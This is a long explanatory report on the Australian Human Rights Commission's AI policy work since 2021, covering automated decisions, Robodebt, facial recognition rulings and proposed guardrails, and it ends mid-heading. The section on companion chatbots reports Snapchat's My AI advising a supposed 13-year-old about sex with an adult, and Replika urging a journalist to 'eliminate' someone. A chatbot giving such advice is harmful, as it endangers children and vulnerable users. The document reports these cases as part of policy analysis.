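# The Australian Human Rights Commission's work on artificial intelligence since 2021

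## What is the Commission, and what AI agenda did Lorraine Finlay take over in 2021?

The Australian Human Rights Commission is Australia's national human rights institution. The Australian Government funds it but does not direct its work. It has a President and seven Commissioners. The Commission's *Our people* lists the Commissioners' fields as race, sex, age, disability, children, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander social justice, and human rights in general. The Human Rights Commissioner, who covers the last of these fields, is also responsible for technology. Edward Santow held the post from 2016 to 2021 and spent his last three years on an inquiry into how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect people's rights. Lorraine Finlay succeeded him in November 2021, about six months after the inquiry's final report. Over the next five years she led the Commission's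 work on generative AI, automated decisions, facial recognition and neurotechnology (devices and procedures that record, interpret or alter the activity of the nervous system).

### Powers and limits

The Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986 governs the Commission. The Australian Government's official directory entry, *Australian Human Rights Commission*, lists its functions as resolving complaints, holding public inquiries, running education programs, giving courts independent legal advice on human rights, advising parliaments and governments, and doing research. Much of its AI work is advisory and takes the form of submissions, which are written responses to consultations by departments or parliamentary committees.

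The Commission can help settle a discrimination complaint but cannot rule on it. If a woman believes that an employer's screening software rejected her application because of her sex, she can complain to the Commission, whose staff look into the matter and try to bring the two sides to a settlement. If that fails, the Commission closes the complaint and she may take the employer to a federal court. Only the court can decide that the employer broke the law and order it to pay her, because the Constitution does not allow an administrative body to exercise judicial power. The High Court of Australia applied that rule in *Brandy* in 1995, when it struck down a scheme that gave the Commission's findings the force of a court judgment.

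The process is more limited for complaints that a federal agency has breached human rights in some way other than discrimination. The Commission can inquire, attempt a settlement and, as a last step, report to the Attorney-General, but no court can enforce its finding.

The Commission also cannot write binding rules for AI or fine a company that misuses it. Since December 2023 it has been able to issue compliance notices to employers that fail to take steps against sexual harassment and sex discrimination, though it must ask a court to enforce them. It has no similar power for AI. It cannot make the government answer or accept its recommendations either, so it relies mostly on publicity and argument. For example, when the government responded to a United Nations review of Australia's human rights record in 2026, the Commission thought the commitments too weak and issued a public statement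 of concern, which LawFuel's *Australian Human Rights Commission disappointed with Australian Government’s response* (2026) reproduced.

### The missing Human Rights Act

Australia has no federal Human Rights Act, which would list people's basic rights and require public bodies to respect them. Such a law would give the Commission's arguments more legal weight. Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have such laws, but these bind their own public authorities, not federal agencies.

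An argument about AI and rights at the federal level therefore has to rest on other law. Four anti-discrimination Acts cover race (1975), sex (1984), disability (1992) and age (2004). They prohibit treating a person worse because of one of these attributes. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, where an unreasonable condition applies to everyone but disadvantages one group more. The rule against indirect discrimination is well suited to software, because a program can disadvantage older applicants without recording anyone's age. But the Acts cover only the attributes they name. A lender's model that gives lower scores to everyone in a poor suburb may be unfair without being unlawful, unless the suburb is a proxy for an attribute such as race.

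The Privacy Act 1988 governs how organisations handle personal information. A separate office has enforced it since 2000, when the Privacy Commissioner's role was split from the Commission. Australia has also ratified treaties, most importantly the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Commission may assess federal conduct against the Covenant, but a person cannot sue under a treaty until Parliament writes its terms into domestic law.

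In 2020, the United Kingdom's Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached a man's right to private life by scanning faces in public with live facial recognition, under rules that left officers too much discretion. He could bring that claim because the United Kingdom has a Human Rights Act. Australia has no equivalent federal Act, so a person who objected to the same conduct by its federal police could not.

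The gap also makes AI law harder to draft. If a country lists rights in a statute, its rules about risky AI can refer to that list. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), a submission to a later government consultation, argued that without such a statute, any scheme for classifying AI by risk must refer expressly to domestic human rights law and to Australia's international obligations.

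The Commission proposed a model for a human rights Act in March 2023. Public authorities would have to consider human rights when making decisions and act compatibly with those rights. People could go to court if an authority failed to do so, but courts could not strike down an Act of Parliament. Rosalind Croucher, then President, called the Act "the best way to anchor the promotion and protection of human rights" (quoted in Biometric Update, *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias*). The Commission cited biased algorithms in public decisions as one danger, but AI was a minor part of its case. Biometric Update noted that the 380-page paper did not explicitly mention biometrics or facial recognition.

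A parliamentary committee on human rights also recommended a Human Rights Act in May 2024, but Parliament has not passed one. *‘Time for the government to act’* (Taylor, 2026) reported that campaigners brought a petition with more than 50,000 signatures to Parliament House on 20 August 2026. The Human Rights Act campaign was still recruiting supporters in November 2026 (*Australian Human Rights Act*).

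### The 2021 Final Report

Santow's inquiry, the Human Rights and Technology Project, began in July 2018. The Commission published an issues paper at the start and a discussion paper with draft proposals in December 2019, and consulted after each. The *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (the 2021 Final Report) followed in May 2021 with 38 recommendations. Many of the later recommendations concern making digital technology accessible to people with disability. The part on AI deals mainly with decisions that have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as whether they receive a benefit, a loan or a visa.

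Three terms recur in it and in everything the Commission wrote afterwards.

*Automated decision-making* is the use of software, with or without AI, to make all or a substantial part of a decision about a person. Robodebt, a federal scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their yearly income, was automated decision-making without AI.

*Algorithmic bias* means unfair outputs from a decision tool, whether or not they amount to unlawful discrimination. For example, a recruitment program trained on a company's past hires, most of them men, may rank women lower.

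A *human rights impact assessment* is a structured check of which rights a system affects and how its operator will prevent or remedy harm, done before the system is used. Before using software to rank applicants, for example, a housing agency might test whether the ranking disadvantages people with disability and set up a way to appeal.

The Commission's most demanding recommendations were for government. It wanted legislation to require an impact assessment, with public consultation, before any federal department or agency used AI to make administrative decisions. The government would have to tell people when AI had played a material part in a decision about them, and how to challenge that decision. Agencies should not use AI to make decisions they could not give reasons for. The Commission also wanted people to be able to ask an independent tribunal to reconsider these decisions on their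 merits, and it asked for an audit of the AI that agencies were already using or planning to use.

These demands support one another, because people who do not know that software was involved cannot suspect it of bias, and without reasons for a decision they have little to put before a tribunal. The Commission proposed lighter duties for companies, mainly to notify people when AI materially affected a decision. It also proposed a legal presumption that a company is liable for its decisions however it makes them, so that it could not blame the software.

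On facial recognition, the Commission asked federal, state and territory governments to legislate, and to suspend high-risk uses until they had.

### The AI Safety Commissioner

The new office was the most ambitious institutional proposal. The Commission raised the idea in the 2019 discussion paper and set it out in recommendations 22 and 23 of the 2021 Final Report. It argued that discrimination, consumer, privacy and financial regulation already contained much of the law needed for AI, but that the bodies enforcing it often lacked the technical knowledge to apply it. For example, a regulator that knows lending law may still be unable to tell whether a bank's credit model breaks it. The Commission therefore proposed a specialist office to help all of these regulators, rather than one new regulator for AI.

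Recommendation 22 would have the government establish an AI Safety Commissioner as an independent statutory office, to promote safety and protect human rights in the development and use of AI. It would have four tasks:

- build regulators' technical capacity to deal with AI in the areas they already oversee
- monitor and investigate developments and trends in the use of AI, especially where the risk to human rights is high
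- give policy makers independent expert advice on AI and human rights
- issue guidance to government and business on complying with the law and with ethical requirements when they use AI

Under Recommendation 23, the office should be independent in its structure, operations and legal mandate. Its funding should be adequate and come wholly or mainly from the Australian Government, which would keep it from depending on the industry it watched. It should draw on a range of expertise, including through an advisory committee, and be required to consider how AI affects vulnerable and marginalised people.

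Neither recommendation gave the office enforcement powers. It could not ban a product, impose a penalty or decide a complaint, and the Commission itself had much the same limits. Without these powers, the office would not compete with existing regulators over who was in charge, and companies might speak more freely to an adviser than to a prosecutor. But its value would depend on other bodies having adequate laws and choosing to use them, and where no regulator had a relevant power, training would not create one.

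### Lorraine Finlay

Finlay was a lawyer with no published background in technology when she took over this agenda. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights Commissioner* records that she had been a state prosecutor in Western Australia, worked at the High Court, and taught criminal, constitutional and international human rights law for over a decade at institutions including Murdoch University. She then served as senior human trafficking specialist with Australia's mission to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. She holds a doctorate in law from the University of Queensland and master's degrees from New York University and the National University of Singapore.

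Attorney-General Michaelia Cash announced Finlay's appointment in September 2021, saying that she would protect "traditional rights and freedoms in Australia", according to SBS's *Who is Lorraine Finlay, Australia's new Human Rights Commissioner?* Some LGBTIQ+ Australians feared that she would reverse years of advocacy. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Morrison government must commit to an open, merit-based selection process* criticised the government for appointing her without such a process. The Centre's director at the time, Hugh de Kretser, became Finlay's colleague in July 2024 as President of the Commission. None of the reported criticism concerned AI.

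In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Lorraine Finlay commences term as Human Rights Commissioner*, Finlay said that her immediate focus would be rights and freedoms in the COVID-19 pandemic, after 18 months of restrictions. AI was one of many issues in her remit, which covered technology; freedom of speech, religion, movement and association; business and human rights; modern slavery; emergency responses; and refugees and asylum seekers.

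The Australian Government directory lists Finlay's term as 22 November 2021 to 21 November 2026. On 10 November 2026, Watson (2026) reported in *Dr Lorraine Finlay to leave Human Rights Commission* that Finlay would leave at the end of her term. A 2022 change to the law limits commissioners to seven years in total, so a second term could have lasted at most two years.

No successor to Finlay had been announced by early December 2026. The latest items in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Media centre*, which run to 1 December, include no new appointment. Finlay was still in office in July 2026, when the Commission's *Technology and human rights* page named her. The post has been vacant before, as the Commission's list of past office holders has no Human Rights Commissioner between 2012 and 2014. When several other posts became vacant in 2023, the President filled them as acting commissioner.

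### Main documents since 2021

The list below gives the Commission's main publications on AI and neurotechnology. It leaves out submissions on related subjects, such as privacy reform, the metaverse and foreign interference through social media, which the Commission counted in 2023 as part of the same body of work.

- May 2021: *Human Rights and Technology Final Report*
- December 2022: guidance on AI and discrimination in insurance pricing and underwriting
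- Mid-2023: *Utilising Ethical AI in the Education System*, submission
- 26 July 2023: *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023), submission
- 2024: *Protecting Cognition*, background paper on neurotechnology
- 2024: the Australian Human Rights Commission's submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence
- 7 August 2024: *Criminalising deepfake sexual material* (2024), submission
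- 4 October 2024: *Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings*, submission
- By July 2026: *Peace of Mind*, report on neurotechnology
- 16 July 2026: *Human rights belong at the centre of Australia's AI future*, opinion piece by Finlay
- November 2026: *Breaking Trust*, report on synthetic media, covered by Watson (2026), in *Human Rights Commission concerned over A.I deepfakes*

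## What harms did the Commission identify in 2023, and what remedies did it propose?

The Commission gave its main response to generative AI on 26 July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources was consulting on whether Australia needed new rules for AI, and the Commission replied with 47 recommendations. About a third repeated the 2021 Final Report. The new ones covered subjects such as privacy, chatbots, false information and dismissal from work.

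Earlier that month, Finlay (2023) had suggested in a newspaper opinion piece, *Australia needs to be a world leader in ethical AI*, that the government could immediately appoint an AI Safety Commissioner and businesses could immediately start carrying out human rights impact assessments. She described AI as "neither friend nor foe" and put the responsibility on the people using it.

### Privacy and consent

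Developers train language models on very large amounts of data, some of it personal, and the Commission noted that they had disclosed little about where the data came from. Removing names gives limited protection, because software can sometimes work out whom the records describe, which is called re-identification. The Commission also described a "mosaic effect", in which a company combines data that may reveal little by itself, such as a person's browsing history, with other data to build a detailed profile and infer the person's health or political views.

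Privacy law relies heavily on consent, which the Commission considered a weak safeguard. People often use services they know are bad for their privacy. Some have no realistic alternative, and companies' terms are usually take-it-or-leave-it. Using a service is therefore poor evidence that people approve of what it does with their data. In a 2020 survey by Australia's Consumer Policy Research Centre, 76% of people thought it unfair for companies to use personal information to make predictions about them.

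The Commission asked the government to consider privacy rules that do not leave individuals to protect themselves. It gave two examples, both from the Centre, and did not choose between them. One was a duty on businesses to act in their customers' interests when they handle data, similar to duties in finance. The other was a power for regulators to stop or restrict harmful uses of data, much as they can with unsafe products.

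### Companion chatbots

The Commission's evidence on chatbots was mostly about two products. Snapchat, a messaging app, had introduced My AI as a "friend" for its users. Researchers from the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, posed as a 13-year-old and, over a series of messages, got advice from My AI about having sex with a 31-year-old. Replika, an app that learns to imitate a companion, advised an Italian journalist to "eliminate" someone who hated AI. Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

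In Recommendations 7 to 9, the Commission called for robust safeguards in consumer chatbots, intensive testing of them, and specific regulation to prevent harmful responses. It wanted the tests to use varied conversations over a prolonged period. Tests with single questions could have missed the bad advice in the My AI case, which came after several exchanges.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The Commission referred to "countless" examples of harmful behaviour by Replika but gave no rate. Recommendation 9 also left out the hardest part of the law, because the Commission did not define a harmful response or say which regulator should decide.

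The Commission had already asked for safety at the design stage in *Human Rights in the Digital Age*, its April 2023 submission on the United Nations' planned Global Digital Compact. It recommended that the Compact include the Safety by Design principles of the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator.

### Deepfakes and disinformation

A deepfake is a realistic but false image, video or recording of a real person. Fraudsters use cloned voices to persuade people that a relative needs money. The Commission cited an estimate that 90% of deepfakes were pornographic, and described a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, after which the Dow Jones share index fell 0.3% in four minutes. It recommended funding for detection tools, public education, and a review of whether existing law could deal with harmful deepfakes.

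Disinformation is falsehood spread deliberately, unlike misinformation, which is spread by honest mistake. The Commission was especially concerned about campaigns that use fake accounts to manipulate public debate. A Russian "troll farm" reportedly had US$1.25 million a month to interfere in the 2016 American presidential election, and the Commission thought that language models would probably make such campaigns faster and cheaper to run. This forecast was reasonable, but the Commission had little evidence that the change had already happened.

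The Commission proposed a permanent government taskforce against online manipulation. Social media companies would have to report suspected misinformation and disinformation to the taskforce. Schools would teach pupils how algorithms choose what they see online, and a public campaign would educate adults. The Commission made a separate submission on AI in education to a parliamentary committee.

The Commission also warned against letting any one body, including the government taskforce it had proposed, become "the sole arbiter of 'truth'". Officials could use rules against false information to censor unpopular opinions, and some claims that look false turn out to be true. The Commission therefore wanted the taskforce to report publicly on its work, and any limit on speech to be strictly justified and no greater than necessary. It raised similar doubts about a draft federal bill on misinformation.

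Recommendation 13 fits poorly with this caution. The Commission's reasoning discussed reports of suspected interference, but the recommendation covers all suspected misinformation. Read literally, it would have companies report people's honest mistakes to a government body.

### The carbon cost of training

The Commission included environmental damage among AI's harms because international bodies increasingly recognise a right to a healthy environment. Its main figure, that training a single large language model emits about 300,000 kg of carbon dioxide, was wrong. The Commission attributed the figure to a 2019 estimate by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

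The estimate comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The figure of 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) was for a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many possible designs for a model. A single training run of a large version of the Transformer, one of the models studied in the paper, emitted an estimated 192 pounds (87 kg).

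The figure was also 88 times too high for the search, which emitted 3.2 tonnes according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Strubell and her colleagues had assumed that the developers tested each design on the full task, but the developers had used a small substitute task. They also ran the search in an unusually efficient Google data centre. The correction came out two years before the Commission's submission, which cited a 2020 journal article instead of the original paper.

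The broader concern is better supported, since later models used far more energy. The 2021 paper put GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, at 552 tonnes. For Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives 72,816 tonnes and Epoch AI, a research group, about 154,000. The gap between these estimates supports Recommendation 10, under which companies that train or deploy AI would report its environmental impact themselves.

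### Robodebt and government decisions

Robodebt gave the Commission its strongest Australian evidence. The scheme worked as follows:

1. Software compared the yearly income that the tax office had on record for a person with the income the person had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency.
2. It treated any difference as a sign of undeclared income, which the person then had to explain.
3. If the person did not supply pay records, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights in the year.
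4. It recalculated the person's benefits from these averages and issued a debt notice for any apparent overpayment.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so averaging income over a year could produce false debts. Suppose a student earned $26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months and correctly reported no income. Averaging made it look as if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no job.

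The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and led to a settlement that Biometric Update put at $1.8 billion. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on it weeks before the Human Rights Commission made its submission. One mother told the inquiry that her son had taken his own life hours after learning of a $2,000 debt.

For federal decisions, the Commission repeated its 2021 calls for notice and for merits review, in which a tribunal can make a new decision instead of only checking whether the agency followed the law. It also proposed that people keep any existing legal right to reasons, however the agency made its decision. They could also ask for a technical explanation of how the system worked, in enough detail for an expert to check it.

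These protections would have helped some of Robodebt's victims, since a technical explanation would have revealed the averaging. But the Commission used the scheme to argue against systems that cannot give clear reasons, even though Robodebt's method was simple enough to explain in a sentence. Welfare recipients could also already seek merits review at a tribunal, which set aside some of these debts from 2017, but this was not enough to stop the scheme.

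The recommendations on notice and merits review leave another gap because they mention only AI, which Robodebt did not use. In 2021 the Commission defined AI to include some forms of automation, but in 2023 it adopted the Department's definitions, which treat AI and automated decision-making as separate terms. A law that followed the recommendations' wording closely might not cover a scheme like Robodebt.

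The Commission thought that having an official approve the software's recommendations, a common safeguard, was not enough by itself, because people tend to trust a computer's answer instead of checking it. This habit is known as automation bias. The Commission's September 2023 submission to the United Nations, *Centring Human Rights in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point and recommends training the people who oversee these systems.

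### Company decisions

The Commission relied mainly on American cases to show bias in company decisions. Amazon tried software that compared applicants' résumés with those of its existing engineers, most of whom were men, and it marked women down. Many hospitals used a program that used past spending on patients to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients had less money to spend on care, so the program underestimated their needs. The hospital case rests on a 2019 study and is better evidence than most in the submission. Neither case shows how common such bias is in Australia.

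People usually have no legal right to reasons for a company's decision. The Commission supported such a right in principle but did not recommend creating one. It repeated its 2021 call for companies to notify people about the use of AI. It also recommended requiring AI products used for important decisions about people to have a built-in way to produce explanations. Whether a worker was told the reason for a dismissal is already relevant under employment law, and the Commission said that businesses should not rely on AI for dismissals unless the AI could provide genuine reasons.

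Two further proposals would make it easier to bring a case. The first is the presumption of liability from the 2021 Final Report, which a company could rebut with evidence. The presumption would not make a decision unlawful. If a bank's software refused a woman a loan and she alleged sex discrimination, she would still have to prove the discrimination.

The second proposal addresses that problem of proof. If a court ordered the bank to produce information about the decision, and the bank could not comply because its software was too opaque, the court could treat the missing explanation as evidence against the bank (an "adverse inference"). Regulators and dispute resolution bodies that already had the power to demand the information could do the same. A company would then have less to gain from using a system that nobody can explain.

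The Commission accepted that small and medium-sized firms might struggle to pay for explanations or produce them in time. It proposed requiring the firms that design AI products to build in explanations and give buyers clear instructions. It added that research centres could develop cheaper methods and the government could publish guidance. For decisions with serious effects, it said the expense "must be overcome".

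Putting the duty on designers is sensible, because one developer can solve the problem for thousands of customers. But developers may pass on the cost, and some small firms design their own products. The Commission did not estimate the cost or propose an exemption or lighter duty for small firms. It also reported a warning from people it consulted that a purely technical explanation may do little to help someone understand or challenge a decision.

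### Facial recognition

The Commission repeated its 2021 call for a moratorium on high-risk uses of facial recognition. Recommendation 42 covers facial recognition and other biometric technology when it is used to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, or where there is a high risk to human rights, such as in policing. The moratorium would not stop people from unlocking their phones with their faces.

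The moratorium's limits are not entirely clear. In explaining it, the Commission said it would apply *only* to decisions affecting legal or similarly significant rights, and left out the second situation. A shop that scans every customer to find known thieves might be covered by the recommendation but not by the explanation.

For the permanent law, the Commission supported in principle a model law from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. Santow, the previous Human Rights Commissioner, co-wrote it. The Commission recommended that the government consult on the model law with a view to implementing it.

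The Commission based its case for regulating facial recognition on mass surveillance, wrongful arrests after false matches, and higher error rates for women and people from racial minorities. It also cited a benefit of the technology, but chose a poor example. It wrote that police in Delhi had used facial recognition in 2018 to reunite nearly 3,000 missing children with their parents in four days, and Finlay repeated this in her opinion piece. Hudson (2018), in *Technology helps police identify 3,000 missing children in four days*, had reported only that police had identified 2,930 children and were still working to reunite them with their families.

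Later reports on the software were much worse. In August 2018 a police lawyer told the Delhi High Court that it was only 2% accurate (NDTV, *2 Percent Accuracy In Delhi Police Facial Recognition Software, Court Told*, 2018). In January 2019 the court said the software had not helped to solve any missing-child case (Business Standard, *Unacceptable that facial recognition software was not helpful in missing kids cases*, 2019). The Carnegie Endowment (2020) put its accuracy in August 2019 below 1%. The four-day trial and the court cases may have involved different searches, but the Commission presented the trial's success as settled fact.

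Two Australian cases have since tested what existing law covers. In 2023 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, was already investigating Bunnings, a hardware chain, and Kmart, a discount retailer. The Privacy Act requires consent to collect biometric information, with some exceptions.

Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 stores at times between 2018 and 2021 to spot repeat offenders. The Privacy Commissioner ruled against it in November 2024, and Bunnings appealed. The Administrative Review Tribunal held on 4 February 2026 that the company had not needed its customers' consent, according to Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* gives the tribunal's reasons, including serious violence and theft by repeat offenders and the many products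 in the stores that could be used as weapons.

According to the OAIC, the tribunal still agreed that Bunnings had not properly notified customers and should have done a formal, documented risk assessment. The Privacy Commissioner did not appeal, and told retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". In *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, Vladimirova feared that the ruling would lead to widespread use of facial recognition in shops.

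Kmart used facial recognition to scan everyone who entered 28 of its stores between June 2020 and July 2022, aiming to detect refund fraud, according to Sivell and Grassi (2025) in *From cameras to compliance*. In August 2025, the Privacy Commissioner found that this broke the law. She ordered Kmart not to use the technology and to apologise publicly, as reported in Information Age's *Kmart facial recognition broke privacy laws, regulator finds*. Kmart appealed, and the tribunal will hear the case in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* (2026). The case may show whether fraud can justify scanning without consent, as violence did for Bunnings.

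The Commission wrote in 2023 that no legislation regulated facial recognition. These cases show that the claim was too strong, at least for shops. But the Bunnings case was finally decided more than four years after the period in question, and the next retailer will need its own assessment. The federal Privacy Act also does not bind state police forces, whose use of the technology was among the Commission's main concerns.

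### Impact assessments

Recommendation 43 repeated the 2021 call for compulsory human rights impact assessments in federal agencies. Agencies would consult the public, focusing on the people most likely to be affected. They would also check whether a decision-making system complied with Australia's human rights obligations, whether it automated any decision that called for an official's discretion, whether people could review its decisions, and whether legislation authorised it. Checking for legislative authority could have exposed Robodebt's lack of a lawful basis.

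The Commission also suggested requiring assessments from organisations that develop AI, but none of its 47 recommendations would impose that duty. In 2021 it had wanted the AI Safety Commissioner to create an assessment tool for companies, and by 2023 it considered this urgent.

In September 2023, the Australian Human Rights Commission published its *Human Rights Impact Assessment Tool* for banks, which it had developed with National Australia Bank. The first two of the tool's 43 questions ask whether AI plays a material part in a decision and whether that decision seriously affects someone, as the refusal of a loan would. If so, the bank works through questions about its training data, fairness tests, explanations and complaints process, including whether any data could act as a proxy for a protected attribute and whether the bank avoids opaque AI.

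The tool turns the Commission's general principles into questions that a bank's staff can answer, but it is voluntary. A bank assesses itself, consults outsiders only where practicable, and does not have to publish the result. Using the tool does not protect a bank that discriminates. In the same month, the Commission urged the United Nations to favour national regulation over self-regulation. It also told the UN that its earlier guidance for insurers had been successful, but gave no evidence.

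Federal agencies now have an AI impact assessment tool too. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) issued advice to government staff on using it, whereas the Commission had asked for legislation making human rights assessments compulsory.

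## What AI law did the Commission seek in 2024, and what did the government do?

In July 2023 the Commission wanted the government to review existing laws and pass an AI Act that would fill the gaps without duplicating those laws. It made two more submissions on AI law in 2024. In September 2024 the government set out three options for imposing new duties on high-risk AI, including an Act covering the whole economy, which the Commission supported in its second submission that year. The government dropped the proposed duties in December 2025 and chose to rely on existing laws.

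### The submission to the Senate

The Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Adopting AI in Australia* (2024), sent to the committee on 15 May, recommended that the government:

- strengthen existing laws, then pass AI-specific legislation if some risks still fell outside them
- take a human rights-centred approach to developing and using AI
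- establish a national AI Commissioner as an independent statutory office
- look for ways to identify, prevent and disrupt AI-generated disinformation and foreign interference
- support independent research to help counter interference campaigns on social media
- work more closely with companies to understand and reduce AI's effect on the climate

The words "if necessary" in the first recommendation left open whether Australia needed an AI Act at all.

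Much of the submission was about false content. Its examples included a fake video from March 2022 of Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender, and an altered video telling a Pakistani candidate's supporters to boycott the 2024 election. The Commission wanted watermarks on AI-generated content as a priority. It also wanted the government to treat deepfakes as high-risk AI, particularly in pornography or when they could influence elections. Neither request was among the six recommendations.

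These examples show that people were making political deepfakes, but not that the fakes changed votes. The Senate committee noted that AI appeared to have had no significant impact on the American election of November 2024. According to the Australian Government's (2026) response to the committee, a federal taskforce concluded that AI did not interfere with the running of Australia's 2025 election and probably did not affect trust in the results.

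### The government's proposed guardrails

In January 2024, the government reported that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. On 5 September, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed mandatory guardrails in its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. These guardrails are duties for the developers who build high-risk AI and the deployers who use it to provide a product or service.

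An organisation would decide whether a use of AI was high-risk by considering how severe and widespread its effects could be on:

- a person's human rights, under Australian law and Australia's international obligations
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
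- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law

Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. The Department also proposed to cover every general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, because nobody can foresee all the uses of a model that adapts to many tasks.

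Organisations responsible for high-risk AI would have to:

1. publish who is accountable for it and how they will comply with the rules
2. identify and reduce its risks
3. protect the system and check the quality and origin of its data
4. test it before use and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure that people can oversee it and step in
6. tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when content is AI-generated
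7. give people affected by it a way to challenge the result
8. share information with the other companies that supply or use it
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. assess and certify that they have complied

The paper set out three ways to make these duties law. Option one was to amend existing laws sector by sector. Option two was a framework Act with shared definitions and guardrails. It would take effect only when Parliament amended other laws to refer to it, and existing regulators would enforce it. Option three was an AI Act that applied directly across the economy, with an independent regulator to enforce it where existing regulators could not.

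The Department did not choose between the options, but it gave a good argument for option three, an AI Act. Many existing laws bind the company that uses an AI system but not the one that built it, and most apply only after harm has occurred. Amending laws sector by sector could leave those gaps open. The Department accepted that an AI Act might duplicate other laws, and suggested exempting sectors whose own rules were at least as strict.

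The paper cited the Commission's 2023 submission twice, for the case of hiring software that discriminated against women and for the risk of unequal outcomes between groups. But officials drew the guardrails mainly from the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill, which was also the model for option three.

### The Commission's eight recommendations

The Commission replied on 4 October 2024, the last day of the consultation. Its submission, *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), asked for a preventative, risk-based approach centred on human rights, and supported option three. The only reason it gave for preferring that option was the need for consistency; it did not use the Department's stronger point about reaching developers. The Commission also said that an AI Act would take time, and that the government should not delay urgent reforms while preparing one.

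The Commission also asked for clear timelines. It complained that the government had not carried out most of the Commission's 2021 recommendations and that reform was not keeping up with the technology.

The Department had presented principles and a list of uses as alternative ways to define high-risk AI. The Commission wanted both. Principles can cover new technology, while businesses can see from a non-exhaustive list that certain uses, such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, are high-risk. The Department had warned that a list could cover harmless tools, and noted that the European Union exempts tools that do only a narrow procedural task. The Commission did not say whether it wanted similar exemptions.

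Two recommendations would amend the guardrails. The Commission wanted guardrail two, on managing risk, to mention human rights expressly. This would change less than it seems, because the Department already expected organisations to identify risks using its high-risk principles, the first of which concerned human rights. The Commission also argued that an organisation whose product might limit people's rights should have to justify the limit, but it did not include that duty in the recommendation.

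Under guardrail seven, organisations would have to give people enough information to challenge a result. The Commission wanted the rule to require this information to be understandable and accessible.

The Commission also recommended banning AI uses that pose an "unacceptable risk", as the European Union does. Its examples were facial recognition, sexual deepfakes, and social scoring, in which a government or company rates people by their conduct.

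Facial recognition does not fit the unacceptable-risk category. The Commission asked only for the same partial moratorium as before, until Parliament passed a specific law such as the model law the Commission had supported in 2023. A temporary, partial halt is too weak for an unacceptable risk, and a technology that a good law can make acceptable belongs in the high-risk category. The European Union avoids this problem by judging each use separately. It bans some biometric systems, such as those that sort people by sensitive characteristics, and treats others as high-risk.

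The final recommendation, for an AI Commissioner, has a similar problem. It asks for the office "as proposed" in 2021, which had no enforcement powers, although the Commission described a role in "law reform, enforcement and community engagement". The Department had proposed a regulator to monitor and enforce the guardrails. The Commission considered that too narrow, and wanted an office that would also educate the public, advise organisations and train other regulators.

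Enforcement powers could make companies less willing to ask the office for advice. Many regulators both advise and enforce, but the Commission did not explain how it would handle the conflict. In May it had also described the AI Commissioner's task as helping Australia adopt AI, which could conflict with enforcement.

### What a rejected job applicant would gain

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a company. Its screening software marks down anyone with a career break and selects 200 of the men and 100 of the women for interview. It rejects a qualified woman who spent two years at home with a child.

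Her best claim under the Sex Discrimination Act is indirect discrimination. She must identify the condition the software applied and show that it disadvantages women. The employer must then prove that the condition was reasonable. Getting that far is hard, because the employer or its supplier has the figures and she may not know that software rejected her.

She could instead use the Fair Work Act, the main federal employment law. If she alleges that the company refused to hire her because of her sex, the company must prove that sex was not a reason. But that may be easy for a manager who did not know about the software's effect on women.

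The Commission warned that opaque AI could create "an unattainable burden of proof" under both kinds of law. Its concern about access to information was sound, but the warning was too strong because both kinds already put part of the burden on the employer.

The guardrails would help her in several ways:

- Testing under guardrail four might show that the software selected men at twice the rate of women, and the company could fix it before she applied.
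- Guardrail six would require the company to tell her that it had used AI.
- Guardrail seven would give her a way to complain. With the Commission's amendment, the company would have to explain the result in terms she could understand, for example that her career break had lowered her score.

That explanation would identify the condition, but she would still need the selection rates for men and women. Guardrail nine would require the company to keep its test results for regulators and assessors, so she might need a court order to see them.

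The Commission's other proposals would help her less directly. Listing hiring as high-risk would remove any doubt that the guardrails applied to it, though the Department already thought they should apply. Mentioning human rights in guardrail two would make it harder for the company to overlook discrimination, but would not entitle her to see the company's risk assessment. Under an AI Act, a regulator could investigate the company, but the Department had not settled whether someone in her position could claim compensation. An AI Commissioner like the one proposed in 2021 could advise employers but could not decide her case.

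None of the eight recommendations would change what she has to prove in court. The Commission's 2023 proposal to let courts hold a missing explanation against a company would have helped her more, but the October submission did not repeat it.

### The Senate committee and the case against an AI Act

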